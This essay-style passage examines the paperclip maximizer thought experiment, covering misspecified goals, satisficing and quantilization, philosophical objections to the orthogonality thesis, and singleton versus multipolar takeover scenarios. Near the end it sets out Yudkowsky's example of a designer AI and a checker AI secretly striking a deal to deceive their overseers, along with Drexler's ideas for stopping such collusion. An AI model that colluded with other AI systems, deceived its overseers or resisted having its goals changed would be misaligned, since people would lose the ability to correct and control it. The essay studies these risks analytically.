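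Sometimes the designers specify the wrong goal. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he was in trouble at his first meal, well before he could have turned the whole kingdom to gold. Being less greedy would not have helped, because he still could not have eaten his food. He needed to ask for something else, or to have a helper who knew what he wanted the gold for.

Some researchers want to build such a helper. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an "assistance game", in which the AI's goal is to satisfy a human's utility function, which it isn't told and has to infer from what the person does. The essay gives the example of a babysitting robot instructed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday, the park is on fire. A robot whose only goal is to carry out the instruction takes them anyway. One trying to work out what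 their mother wants can treat her shouting as evidence that she doesn't want them in the park today. This helps only if the robot interprets the evidence well, since a robot with a bad theory of what mothers want could become confidently wrong.

A goal can work well until people push it too hard. Suppose a call centre rewards staff for the number of calls they finish in an hour. If they go from six to eight, they may have learned to solve problems faster, but if they then go to thirty, they are probably hanging up on callers. Once people start aiming at a measure, it stops measuring well, which economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

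LessWrong's entry gives the example of an AI that tries to make people smile, since happy people smile more. It might begin by telling better jokes, but a much more powerful AI could rearrange everyone's face or, in Yudkowsky's version, cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The obvious remedy for this kind of over-optimization is to optimize less hard. The call centre could stop paying for speed above eight calls an hour, or ring some customers back to check whether their broadband had been fixed. The factory story is another example of over-optimization, since the first thousand boxes of paperclips were exactly what the owner wanted.

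An AI can also end up with a goal that nobody chose, as a squiggle maximizer does. Rewording its instructions won't help, because its goal didn't come from a badly worded wish or from a good measure pushed too far. If it put less effort into making squiggles, it would make fewer of them but still nothing that people want. It might be much less dangerous, which would matter a great deal, but it still wouldn't do the work people wanted from it, and they would be relying on its lack of effort to keep them safe.

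The designers would also have to train the machine not to try too hard. If their methods failed to give it the goal they intended, they have little reason to trust that the same methods gave it the right restraint. To fix an unintended goal, they would need better ways to train the right one and to check what goals an AI has, including checks it cannot pass just by giving the answers people hope for.

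### One million paperclips and no more

If the factory story is about pushing a good goal too far, the owner might try ordering a fixed number of paperclips. Suppose he asks for a million, and the AI's utility function scores any outcome with at least a million as 1 and any other outcome as 0. Paperclips beyond the first million don't raise the score, and the AI's expected utility is the probability that it has made at least a million.

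The AI builds a sensible factory, makes a million paperclips and counts them. It is 99.9% confident of success, since a camera might have miscounted or a batch might be too weak to hold paper. Another inspection and a few thousand spares would raise its confidence to 99.99%. In expected utility, that is worth

0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009.

This is a tiny gain, but the AI takes it because its utility function ignores the resources used. Raising the probability to 99.999% adds another 0.00009. Each further nine adds a tenth as much as the last, but never zero, so the AI keeps buying cameras, making spares and perhaps posting guards against thieves. Bostrom describes a case like this in *Superintelligence*. If the AI were asked for exactly a million paperclips, it would stop making spares but would still keep counting.

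Penalizing the AI for what it uses can stop the overrun. If each extra day of work lowers its score by 0.001, a day-long inspection that would add 0.0009 lowers the score overall, so the AI shuts the factory instead. But the owner then has to set a penalty for everything that matters. An AI that loses points for using steel and electricity, but not clean water, has no reason to protect the river.

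Another approach is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing AI might accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing a million paperclips. A plan with a 99.9% chance already meets that threshold, so the AI gains nothing from another inspection.

An AI that accepts any plan with a better than 99% chance of making a million paperclips could still act drastically, depending on how it picks among the plans that pass. Turning a whole country into a paperclip factory would pass, so a pure satisficer could choose it. If the AI considers simple plans first and takes the first one that passes, it will probably build an ordinary factory. This requires a threshold that an ordinary factory can meet, because demanding 99.9999999% would again lead the AI to add cameras and guards. The AI also has to be able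 to meet the threshold without fighting its owner. If there is a 5% chance that he will switch it off halfway, no plan that lets him do so can reach 99%.

The owner could instead limit the effort by telling the AI to run this machine on this wire until five o'clock and then stop, however many paperclips it has made. This works if stopping at five is part of the AI's goal. If its goal is still to make as many paperclips as possible, it could spend the afternoon building a second machine that keeps running after five.

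A more mathematical proposal, called quantilization, limits how hard the AI searches for a plan. The AI starts with plans that a human manager might write, ranks them by how many paperclips it expects each to produce, and picks at random from the best 1%. Suppose that one in a million of the human plans would cause a disaster. Even if all the disastrous plans were in the best 1%, they would make up only one in ten thousand of that group. A maximizer would take the top plan, which might be one of the disastrous ones. But quantilization assumes that people's ordinary plans are nearly always safe, and it gives up most of what a superintelligence could do that a manager could not.

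An AI may also have goals that are easy to satisfy even if nobody limits it. Carlsmith points out that a paperclip maximizer's utility rises in proportion to its resources, so it always has plenty left to gain. Another AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of material and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%. Suppose this AI already has that 99%, and trying to seize power would give it a 95% chance of getting everything and a 5% chance of losing everything. The attempt has an expected value of 95 out of 100, and the AI already has 99, so it does better by not trying.

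### How wrong the values have to be, and how hard the push

Some people who worry about AI go further than the factory story and argue that even slightly wrong values would be disastrous in a superintelligence. They call this the fragility of value. If this is true, wording the order better would help little, because any small error left in it could still ruin the future. Carlsmith has asked whether the argument depends on the AI pursuing its values to an extreme.

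The conflict between making paperclips and giving people what they value doesn't seem to depend on pursuing either goal to an extreme. Even a mild effort toward one produces very little of the other. But paperclips are very different from what people value, so the example doesn't show what happens when an AI's values are only slightly wrong. Carlsmith worries that constantly picturing AIs with goals as alien as paperclips makes the fragility of value, the idea that even small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous, seem more plausible than the argument for it warrants.

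He suggests instead picturing an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, as developers now train their models to be, but whose ideas of these are slightly off. It might consider it honest to leave out a fact that would upset someone. On an ordinary day of answering questions about tax and boilers, it would behave almost exactly like an AI with the right ideas. It would probably cause a catastrophe only if somebody gave it much more power and a much wider choice of actions, so that it could find the unusual cases in which acting on its idea of honesty is very different from acting on ours. Goodhart's law similarly holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

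Carlsmith tends to think that the worry about slightly wrong values depends on somewhat extreme optimization, though he leaves open how extreme, and for which differences in values. He also treats the claim that advanced AIs would optimize that hard as substantive and possibly false. There is still little research on milder kinds of optimization, and it has to explain why anyone would want less of an outcome that really is good, an objection Carlsmith himself raises. The best answer is probably that people aren't sure they have described the good correctly, and a machine that optimizes less hard leaves more room for error.

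### The factory as a satire of business

Some readers think the machine in the story resembles a company. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's version, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies are the ones that pursue a goal with "monomaniacal focus", heedless of the damage. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then took the repayments straight from their earnings.

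Chiang thinks Musk's AI lacks insight, which he defines as the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too. The people who run them may have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that technologists have imagined a superintelligence in their own likeness, because they cannot conceive of moderation as a virtue. Rhizome's essay on *Paperclips*, a computer game by Frank Lantz, similarly calls Bostrom's thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation". The player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip and goes on to convert the universe into paperclips. Early in the game, players have to retrain themselves to put paperclips ahead of money.

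This works as satire and also fits one of the failures rather well. Profit is a fair measure of whether a bakery makes bread that people want, but it is a worse measure when a firm can raise its profits by hiding a fee or polluting a river. Goodhart's law applies to executives as much as to machines. The satire fits Yudkowsky's squiggles badly, because a company's investors did intend it to make money.

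The comparison is much weaker as an argument that nobody need fear AI. Alexander agrees that corporations and superintelligences could both be powerful optimizers that ignore most of what people care about, but he finds it strange to conclude that the AI is therefore imaginary. Stars resemble fusion power plants in many ways, but nobody takes this as proof that fusion power will never exist. He also disputes the history, saying that Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was then living in Chicago, developed the worry before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

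Some commenters on Alexander's post defended Chiang by saying that his real subject was capitalism. That is mostly fair, but Chiang also says that the technologists' fears, though genuine, don't necessarily reflect a real threat. His comparison gives little support to that claim. If a capable organization such as a company can pursue a narrow goal at everyone else's expense, it is easier to believe that a machine could do the same.

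Still, a company is much weaker than the machine in the story. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that corporations are not superintelligences and that a single human does much better than they do in many fields. A firm that set out to cover Kent in strawberry fields would also need the cooperation of thousands of people, many of whom would refuse, resign or go to the press. In a later essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, Chiang dismisses the AI that turns the planet into paperclips and warns instead of "A.I.-supercharged corporations" that wreck the environment and the working class for shareholder value. Such a company might need far fewer employees, which would leave fewer people in a position to refuse.

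## The objection that a superintelligence would see the goal is worthless

The AI in the factory story understands that its owner wanted only one lorryload of paperclips. Many people who hear the story feel that such a clever machine should also understand that a universe full of paperclips is pointless. A person who had grown up wanting nothing but paperclips might notice this one day and pursue something else. If every superintelligence would do something similar, the orthogonality thesis is false for minds that clever, and a paperclip maximizer could not last long.

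Several philosophers have turned this feeling into arguments. They must all answer Bostrom's short argument that the machine would have a reason not to change its goal.

### Why a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal

In 2003, Bostrom used friendship to explain why an agent would preserve its goals. A friend who cares about you does not want to become someone who wants to hurt you, because that would be bad for you. More generally, an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, and changing its goals is one of those options.

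Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers switching to caring about rainforests. It expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its present goal and a thousand if it changes. Its utility function counts only paperclips, so it rates the change as far worse, even if it correctly predicts that it would be delighted with the rainforests afterwards.

The argument covers only final goals, since the machine will drop an instrumental goal whenever it finds a better method. Bostrom also listed exceptions in 2012. An agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, so that they will trust it and make deals with it. An agent might also delete part of its utility function if that part uses a lot of memory and would hardly ever affect a decision.

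In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives another exception, in which the paperclip maximizer does change its goal. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the maximizer and reads its source code. If the maximizer adopts its captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximizer rewrites its goal because this leads to more paperclips, not because it has learned that ecosystems are worth more.

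Bostrom limited his argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, which people may lack. People sometimes change their final goals willingly. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. So the argument is good evidence about what a paperclip maximizer would do, but not about whether powerful AIs will have a clearly identified top goal.

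An agent might also change its goal by accident. The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that no agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, so one of its actions could unexpectedly alter its utility function. She adds that an agent short of time may settle for a good enough action instead of the best one. But an accident could leave the machine with any goal, and there is no particular reason to expect a better one.

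### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual case for danger to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, much as "bank" does if someone argues that banks lend money, that the Thames has two banks, and that the Thames must therefore offer mortgages. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

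1. An AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, the broad kind that people have.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, revise them and act accordingly.
3. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal.
4. So no single kind of intelligence makes both premises of the case for danger true.

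Müller and Cannon support this objection with the example of a chess computer. A program that knows only the board cannot threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to think about its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could step back from the game in this way would not also consider whether chess matters. An adult playing against a small child, for example, can step back and let the child win.

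Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This program can figure out that robbing a bank and bribing its opponent would let it win, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly cannot conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. This line between possible and impossible thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

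Häggström replies that the machine could consider the thought about promises without concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could also consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe so. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise that has no effect on winning isn't better, and a clever machine will see this. It would be mistaken only if "better" referred to some standard beyond its own goal.

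The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not rise above its narrow outlook and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so must have had a different final goal all along, something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal, which is what his critics doubt.

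Müller and Cannon rely heavily on the fact that people revise their goals, but Bostrom's argument may not apply to people. A banker who retrains as a teacher probably cared about children as well as money all along, and one concern came to outweigh the other. A machine with only one concern has nothing to weigh against it, so it can reflect on its goal indefinitely and still approve of it.

If a machine with a single, stable goal is possible, this answers the charge that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. It does not show that anyone will build such a machine. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they could be wrong, and that a badly designed AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very serious damage.

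### Working out what counts as a paperclip

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from how hard it is to say what a paperclip is. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is only 20 nanometres long, or exists only in a computer simulation? Does it count if there is no paper left, and nobody left to use it? Programmers could not answer every such question in advance. Petersen's argument goes like this:

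1. Programmers cannot fully specify a complicated final goal, so the AI must work out the rest for itself.
2. It cannot test its answers against a further goal, because that would then be its real final goal. It has to look for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
3. Its goal must also fit with those of its future selves. Because software is easy to copy, there is no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a successor.
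4. The same holds looking back, so its goal must fit with those of its makers and, through them, with everyone else's.
5. Forming one's own goals by finding what best fits everyone's goals is ethical reasoning, or very close to it.
6. So an AI that has to work out a complicated goal will probably be ethical.

He defends the second step with the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value company and good cheer over money. Even if we say that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and only found a better way to get there, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of looks much like choosing a new final goal.

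For the third step, Petersen returns to Parfit's man who ignores any pain due on a future Tuesday. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined such a person in detail, a woman called Hortense. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks Hortense resembles two agents in conflict more than one agent with an odd preference. If so, some strange goals do make an agent worse at planning. But a paperclip maximizer has no such conflict, because it wants paperclips every day.

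The fourth step, that an AI must look back to its makers' goals, is the weakest. Petersen presents most of his argument as following from things Bostrom already accepts, but this step is his own addition. Knowing where a goal came from is not a reason to share the aims behind it. People who use contraception know why sexual desire evolved, and they don't think they have misunderstood what they want. Similarly, an AI could know that its makers wanted something to hold paper together and still decide whether staples count as paperclips by choosing the simplest definition.

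The makers of a superintelligence could design it to do what they intend, as in an assistance game. It would then have a reason to ask what they wanted paperclips for, but that reason would come from its design, not its intelligence.

Having consistent goals is not enough to make an agent decent either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who tries to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen hopes to rule out such cases by bringing in other people's goals, so his argument depends on that fourth step.

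Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. Someone might specify an object's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the AI had nothing left to work out, and then "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, partly because every step of his argument has to be right. Five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, would have only about a 33% chance of all being right.

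### Whether a goal needs a justification

Engineers call a car autonomous if it can find its own way to an address that the passenger chose. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig uses "full autonomy" to mean the ability to choose the destination as well. He argues that a generally intelligent AI could have it.

His main argument is that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has no authority of its own and must serve some value, and that it would adopt only goals it found justified by values it recognized. He concludes that it would not pursue just any goal we gave it, and that it might replace its original final goal.

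He also argues that learning about the world changes what a goal means. Even Petersen's exact specification would not prevent this. Physicists define the metre as the distance light travels through a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so a goal stated in metres depends on a theory of light. If the theory turned out to be badly wrong, the AI would have to reinterpret its goal. We would have the same trouble following an eighteenth-century chemist's instructions about phlogiston, a substance people then thought escaped from burning things.

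Totschnig is right that a goal could shift in this way, and Bostrom accepts this. But there is no reason to think it would shift towards kindness. For example, an AI that had to revise its theory of metals would presumably make something slightly different from paperclips.

The argument about justification doesn't work. If every goal needs a value to justify it, we can ask what justifies that value. Either the questions never end, or the agent values something without further justification. A paperclip maximizer values paperclips in this way. Totschnig thinks that the AI would change its goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. But if they come from the agent's own will, the AI might still want paperclips.

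He concludes that nobody need fear a paperclip AI or "similar monsters", but also that nobody can expect to control a superintelligence by giving it the right goal. But if we cannot predict which values it will settle on, we cannot rule out values that are as bad for us as the goal of making paperclips.

Totschnig complains that Bostrom and others picture future AIs as being like today's machines, which blindly carry out whatever task they are given. Segerdahl (2022) asks whether it makes sense to picture them as being like us instead. Dennis also finds it hard to imagine a mind that is both superintelligent and so rigid about paperclips, but is not convinced that her "failure of imagination is necessarily a non-existence argument".

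### Intelligence that comes with values

In August 2026, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence involves values from the start. No agent can examine every course of action. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game can go in 30^60 ways, or about 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess.

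An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant, and Heylighen claims that values make this selection. Animals, for example, spit out bitter berries without working out the consequences, because they have evolved to dislike a taste that often means poison. Humans have a huge number of such mechanisms, many of them unconscious. Heylighen claims that a single utility function could not pick out what is relevant, and he concludes that nobody could simply attach high intelligence to an arbitrary goal. A paperclip maximizer would get lost trying to list everything that might obstruct it, including hurricanes, termites and nesting birds.

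Heylighen makes a good case that knowledge and values evolved together in animals. But the best chess programs face the same 4 × 10^88 possibilities and still beat every human player. They estimate which positions tend to lead to wins and ignore most of the rest, so their criteria for relevance come from chess. A paperclip maximizer could similarly learn what tends to lead to paperclips and ignore things that don't affect production, such as termites outside the factory.

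As Heylighen stresses, open-ended problems are much harder than chess, but they are as hard for a benevolent machine as for a paperclip maximizer. An AI that wanted only to cure disease would also have to deal with hurricanes and termites. His argument therefore gives a reason to think that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what matters for its purposes, but no reason to think that this sense must resemble ours.

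He also makes a narrower claim about language models, which learned facts and values from the same human texts. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. Yet he also thinks developers must train these models to refuse requests from terrorists, criminals and hackers. Developers would have much less need to do this if decent values always came with the ability to solve problems.

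### Moral facts and the motive to act on them

People who expect a superintelligence to see that paperclips are worthless often assume that this is a fact it could discover. Moral realists hold that such facts exist, and that cruelty, for example, would be wrong even if everybody enjoyed it. If moral realists are mistaken, the machine could discover that humans find paperclips pointless, but there would be no further fact about what paperclips are worth.

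If the realists are right, a superintelligence might know more about morality than any human does. Whether this would change its behaviour depends on whether anyone who knows an act is wrong must have some motive not to do it. Internalists about motivation hold that they must. If a man says that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal, an internalist will doubt that he means it, while an externalist will accept that he might. Externalists think moral knowledge moves most people only because they also want to do what is right, and a person could lack that desire.

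A moral realist who is also an externalist can accept the orthogonality thesis. They could think that turning people into paperclips is objectively wrong, and that a paperclip maximizer would know this and do it anyway. The maximizer would know the moral facts without wanting to act on them, much as an atheist can learthe rules for taking communion without wanting to follow them.

Häggström makes a similar point with the Ten Commandments. An AI that wants only to win at Go could work out that killing everyone would break them, and not care. He thinks that three things would have to be true for morality to stop it:

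- there is an objectively true morality;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is;
- any such agent that learns it will act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he accepts that most of his defence of the paperclip maximizer would fail if it were true. Since he can't rule it out, he thinks the possibility should lower our estimate of the danger, but not to zero.

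The objection depends mainly on the last condition, which is stronger than ordinary internalism. A thief may feel bad about stealing and steal anyway, and a machine's slight reluctance to kill might not outweigh its goal of making a trillion paperclips. Some internalists claim only that moral knowledge motivates people who are fully rational. As Bostrom pointed out, a machine could plan brilliantly without being rational in that richer sense. To rule out a paperclip maximizer, moral knowledge would have to motivate every sufficiently intelligent agent strongly enough to override whatever else it wanted.

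Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that an AI sees that its goal is wrong but lacks the motivation to change. They ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. But a paperclip maximizer would lack only moral motivation, and would still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

An internalist, who holds that moral knowledge always motivates, could insist that an agent unmoved by a moral fact doesn't really understand it. On this view, a fraudster who gives excellent lectures on honesty doesn't really know that fraud is wrong. This reply protects internalism but makes it much less reassuring, since a machine could outplan us without understanding morality in this sense.

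Even a superintelligence that always did the right thing might not spare us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which pleasure turns out to be the only thing that matters morally. A machine that acted on this might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so it would use our atoms too.

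### Neither independent nor locked together

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She calls the relation between intelligence and values oblique, because she thinks real agents don't divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds values. She denies both that intelligence and values are independent, like axes at right angles, and that all minds approach the same goals as they become more intelligent.

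For example, a missionary who wants above all to save souls may stop believing in souls. She can't just update her facts and keep the same goal, but what she has learned doesn't determine her new one. She might go on to care about people's happiness, their education, or the survival of her church.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström a related picture, in which an AI's final goal changes as the AI learns and may eventually settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal, but if the Tall Order is true, it could settle only on the true morality. There might also be a limited number of goals on which it could settle, like valleys into which a ball can roll. Designers would then have to find out which of these goals are good for people and start the AI so that it settles on one of them.

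This middle position fits the evidence best. It allows for Totschnig's point that learning can change a goal, without assuming the change will be an improvement. It also makes the designers' job harder in one way, because a goal that looks safe at the start might later change.

Experiments might help decide between these views. Researchers could train many AIs to pursue unrelated goals, using no human writing about ethics. If the AIs came to share similar values as they grew more capable, even at the expense of their original goals, this would be strong evidence that intelligence and values are linked. If they had been trained on human books, their agreement might show only that they had learned from the same sources. Even if the link existed, it would be reassuring only if the shared values were kind.

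If a very capable AI made original and correct moral arguments but kept pursuing an arbitrary goal, that would be evidence for the orthogonality thesis. Researchers would need to know what its goal really was, since an AI can be trained to talk well about ethics and can hide what it wants. A determined internalist could still say that the AI did not truly understand its own arguments.

Philosophers might make progress without any experiment by showing that an agent indifferent to morality must make mistakes in planning. This would count against the thesis even on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. Kant's followers have long argued that simply being a consistent agent commits a person to acting ethically. Petersen, who would like them to be right, calls the claim "highly controversial" and doesn't rely on it.

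## Whether the scenario needs one AI facing a united humanity

Many retellings describe a war for the planet between "the AI" and "humanity". The title of *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, uses this framing, but the essay considers a large population of AIs. It compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

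The essay's argument does not need humanity to be united. The phrase "all of us combined" generously assumes that humans would cooperate, and if AIs could beat people who all worked together, they could more easily beat people who didn't. But a reader who often hears "the AI against humanity" may think the paperclip story requires a united humanity, and may dismiss the story because humanity has never agreed on much.

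Bostrom's 2003 paper fits badly with reading the scenario as a war between one AI and a united humanity. His paperclip maximizer isn't hostile to people, and he doesn't treat people as a single side, since one of his worries is a superintelligence that serves only a small group. He also expects people to haggle over the benefits, though he thinks the exact division may matter little if the benefits are vast, because even a tiny share could guarantee a very long and very good life.

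The reading of the scenario as a war between one AI and humanity comes partly from Bostrom, who wrote that an unrivalled superintelligence could kill all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. Those agents would include other AIs as well as people. The catastrophe therefore requires an AI too powerful for anyone to stop, but it doesn't require hatred or a united humanity. The pluralist critics doubt that any one AI would become that powerful or remain so.

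### One agent at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its territory. In a multipolar scenario, by contrast, several AIs or groups hold power and none dominates.

A singleton need not be a single mind. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. People living under a singleton could pursue many different goals, as citizens of a democracy do now, so a paperclip maximizer with no rivals would be an unusually narrow singleton.

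Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international bodies. A good singleton could prevent arms races, for example, but a bad one would have no neighbours. When an ordinary country ruins its economy, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it or set a better example.

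Whether one AI could reach this position depends partly on its head start. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that the head start must be much longer than the time the AI takes to double its capability. If the leader is six months ahead and doubles its capability every month, it will be 2^6 = 64 times as capable as its nearest rival when that rival reaches the leader's starting point. If doubling takes six months, it will be only twice as capable. Millidge leans towards slower doubling, partly because training a new model took three to six months when he wrote and building data centres and power supplies takes months or years.

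An AI with a lead might keep pulling ahead even if it improves slowly. In strategy games such as Civilization, a player with more land can support more cities and soldiers, and so take more land. But when people play against each other, the weaker players usually gang up on the leader. Millidge expects AIs to do the same, and thinks a small group of powerful AIs in rough balance is more likely than a single dominant AI, unless the leader improves exceptionally fast.

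People might also fight each other over the leading AI before it could take over. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that a looming takeover by one AI would provoke attacks from those with something to lose. For example, a government that expected a rival country's AI to dominate the world next year might bomb that country's data centres this year.

### Many services instead of one mind

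In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes a future in which people get superintelligent abilities without building a dominant agent. They would use many AI services, each performing a particular task, such as translating text, designing aircraft or developing new AI services. A translation service might draw on extensive knowledge of psychology and geophysics, but it would use this knowledge only to translate the text it was given and would have no goal for what happens afterwards.

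Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to support this picture, because it implies that a very intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal. In the paperclip factory, one system might forecast demand, another design the machines and a third compare wire suppliers, while the owner approves their plans. None of them would have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

Drexler also distinguishes great abilities from dominance. An AI that can break into today's computers would have an enormous advantage now, but it might have none in a world where people had already used equally capable AIs to find and repair the weaknesses. He suggests that some AI teams could design attacks while others designed defences, and that people could put the best defences in place before anybody built a dangerous agent. People who had prepared well might then live alongside superintelligent agents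 that did not share their values.

But people could still build such agents, and Drexler says the services could make this easier. He imagines somebody giving an AI internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in a company's share price and then crash a power grid. Some people would want an AI that earns them money without supervision, so it is hard to believe everyone would stick to bounded services. Drexler makes a good case that superintelligent abilities don't have to come from one powerful agent, but the safety of his world depends on the defenders preparing first.

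### Whether anything stays unified

Wolf Tivy, an editor at Palladium magazine, argues in *God Hates Singletons* (2023) that no singleton, a single ruler of the whole world, could last. He says minds and states unite only for particular purposes, usually against outside resistance, and fall back into internal conflict when that resistance ends. A singleton would have no outside enemy, so its armies, industries and cities would start competing with each other. Tivy thinks the same would happen inside an AI. Two of its data centres could start with identical goals and end up in an armed dispute over the same electricity.

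Tivy adds that success undermines the values that produced it. Americans in the eighteenth century had a fairly clear idea of liberty, he says, but the society they built in its name has made the idea much less clear. A superintelligence would change the world faster, so its concepts would go out of date faster too. He also cites results in mathematical logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. He takes them to suggest that no mind can guarantee that its future self will keep its goals.

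This is a serious objection to Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be perpetually stable, but a weaker objection to the catastrophe. The Mongol Empire broke apart in a civil war that began in 1260, but its armies had sacked Baghdad two years earlier. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that stayed united for fifty years could do irreversible damage in the first ten. An AI also doesn't need a mathematical proof that its data centres will cooperate, just as a company doesn't need one to open a second office.

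Tivy himself doesn't think disunity would save us. He expects competition among many new forms of intelligent life and writes that if artificial general intelligence works, "it will cause human extinction".

### Living together without agreeing

In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that people can live together without shared values. They treat lasting disagreement as normal. Societies cope with it through conventions and institutions, which differ from place to place and change over time. They think much work on AI alignment assumes that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they could discuss it for long enough, which they doubt.

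One resident of a block of flats might pray at dawn while another works nights and a third plays the drums. They will probably never agree on how to live, but they can agree that nobody makes a noise before nine and set up a committee to deal with complaints. Leibo and colleagues want people to design AI systems in a similar way, so that the systems fit the norms of a particular setting, communities can adjust them, and no single authority decides everything.

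On this view, an AI with a strange goal might be tolerable if it followed the rules. Many people have goals that would be disastrous without limits, but a man who wants to own every postage stamp in the world is harmless as long as he has to buy them. This is probably the pluralists' best point, because it offers a way to live with AIs even if nobody can give them good values. On the war reading, a difference in values already means conflict, which leaves out this possibility, although Carlsmith and the economist Robin Hanson, among others, have asked how people ought to treat agents with other values.

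The drummer, though, follows the rule partly because his neighbours can complain, fine him or play their own music at midnight. A paperclip maximizer would follow a rule only while breaking it would leave it with fewer paperclips. Millidge observes that societies survive criminals when enough other people cooperate and attack is no easier than defence. Institutions could restrain a paperclip maximizer in the same way, but only if they remained strong enough to punish it.

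### Bargains that leave people out

Several powerful AIs might keep each other in check. Yudkowsky (2022) replies in *AGI Ruin* that they could make deals with each other instead. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different utility functions would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

In one of his examples, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by examining the designer's code, both AIs gain by deceiving the people they work for. People can't join the deal because they can't understand a superintelligence's code reliably enough to tell which commitments are real.

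Humans have made bargains like this without being able to inspect each other's reasoning. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. The powers distrusted each other and had conflicting aims, but they preferred dividing the territory to fighting over it.

Drexler thinks that people could easily prevent AIs from colluding. They could use many different systems, give them opposing tasks, keep them from remembering earlier cases and let any one of them expose a bad answer. If ten AIs check a dangerous design and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if they are all copies of one AI, they may all report the design or all stay silent, and the chance could be as low as 20%.

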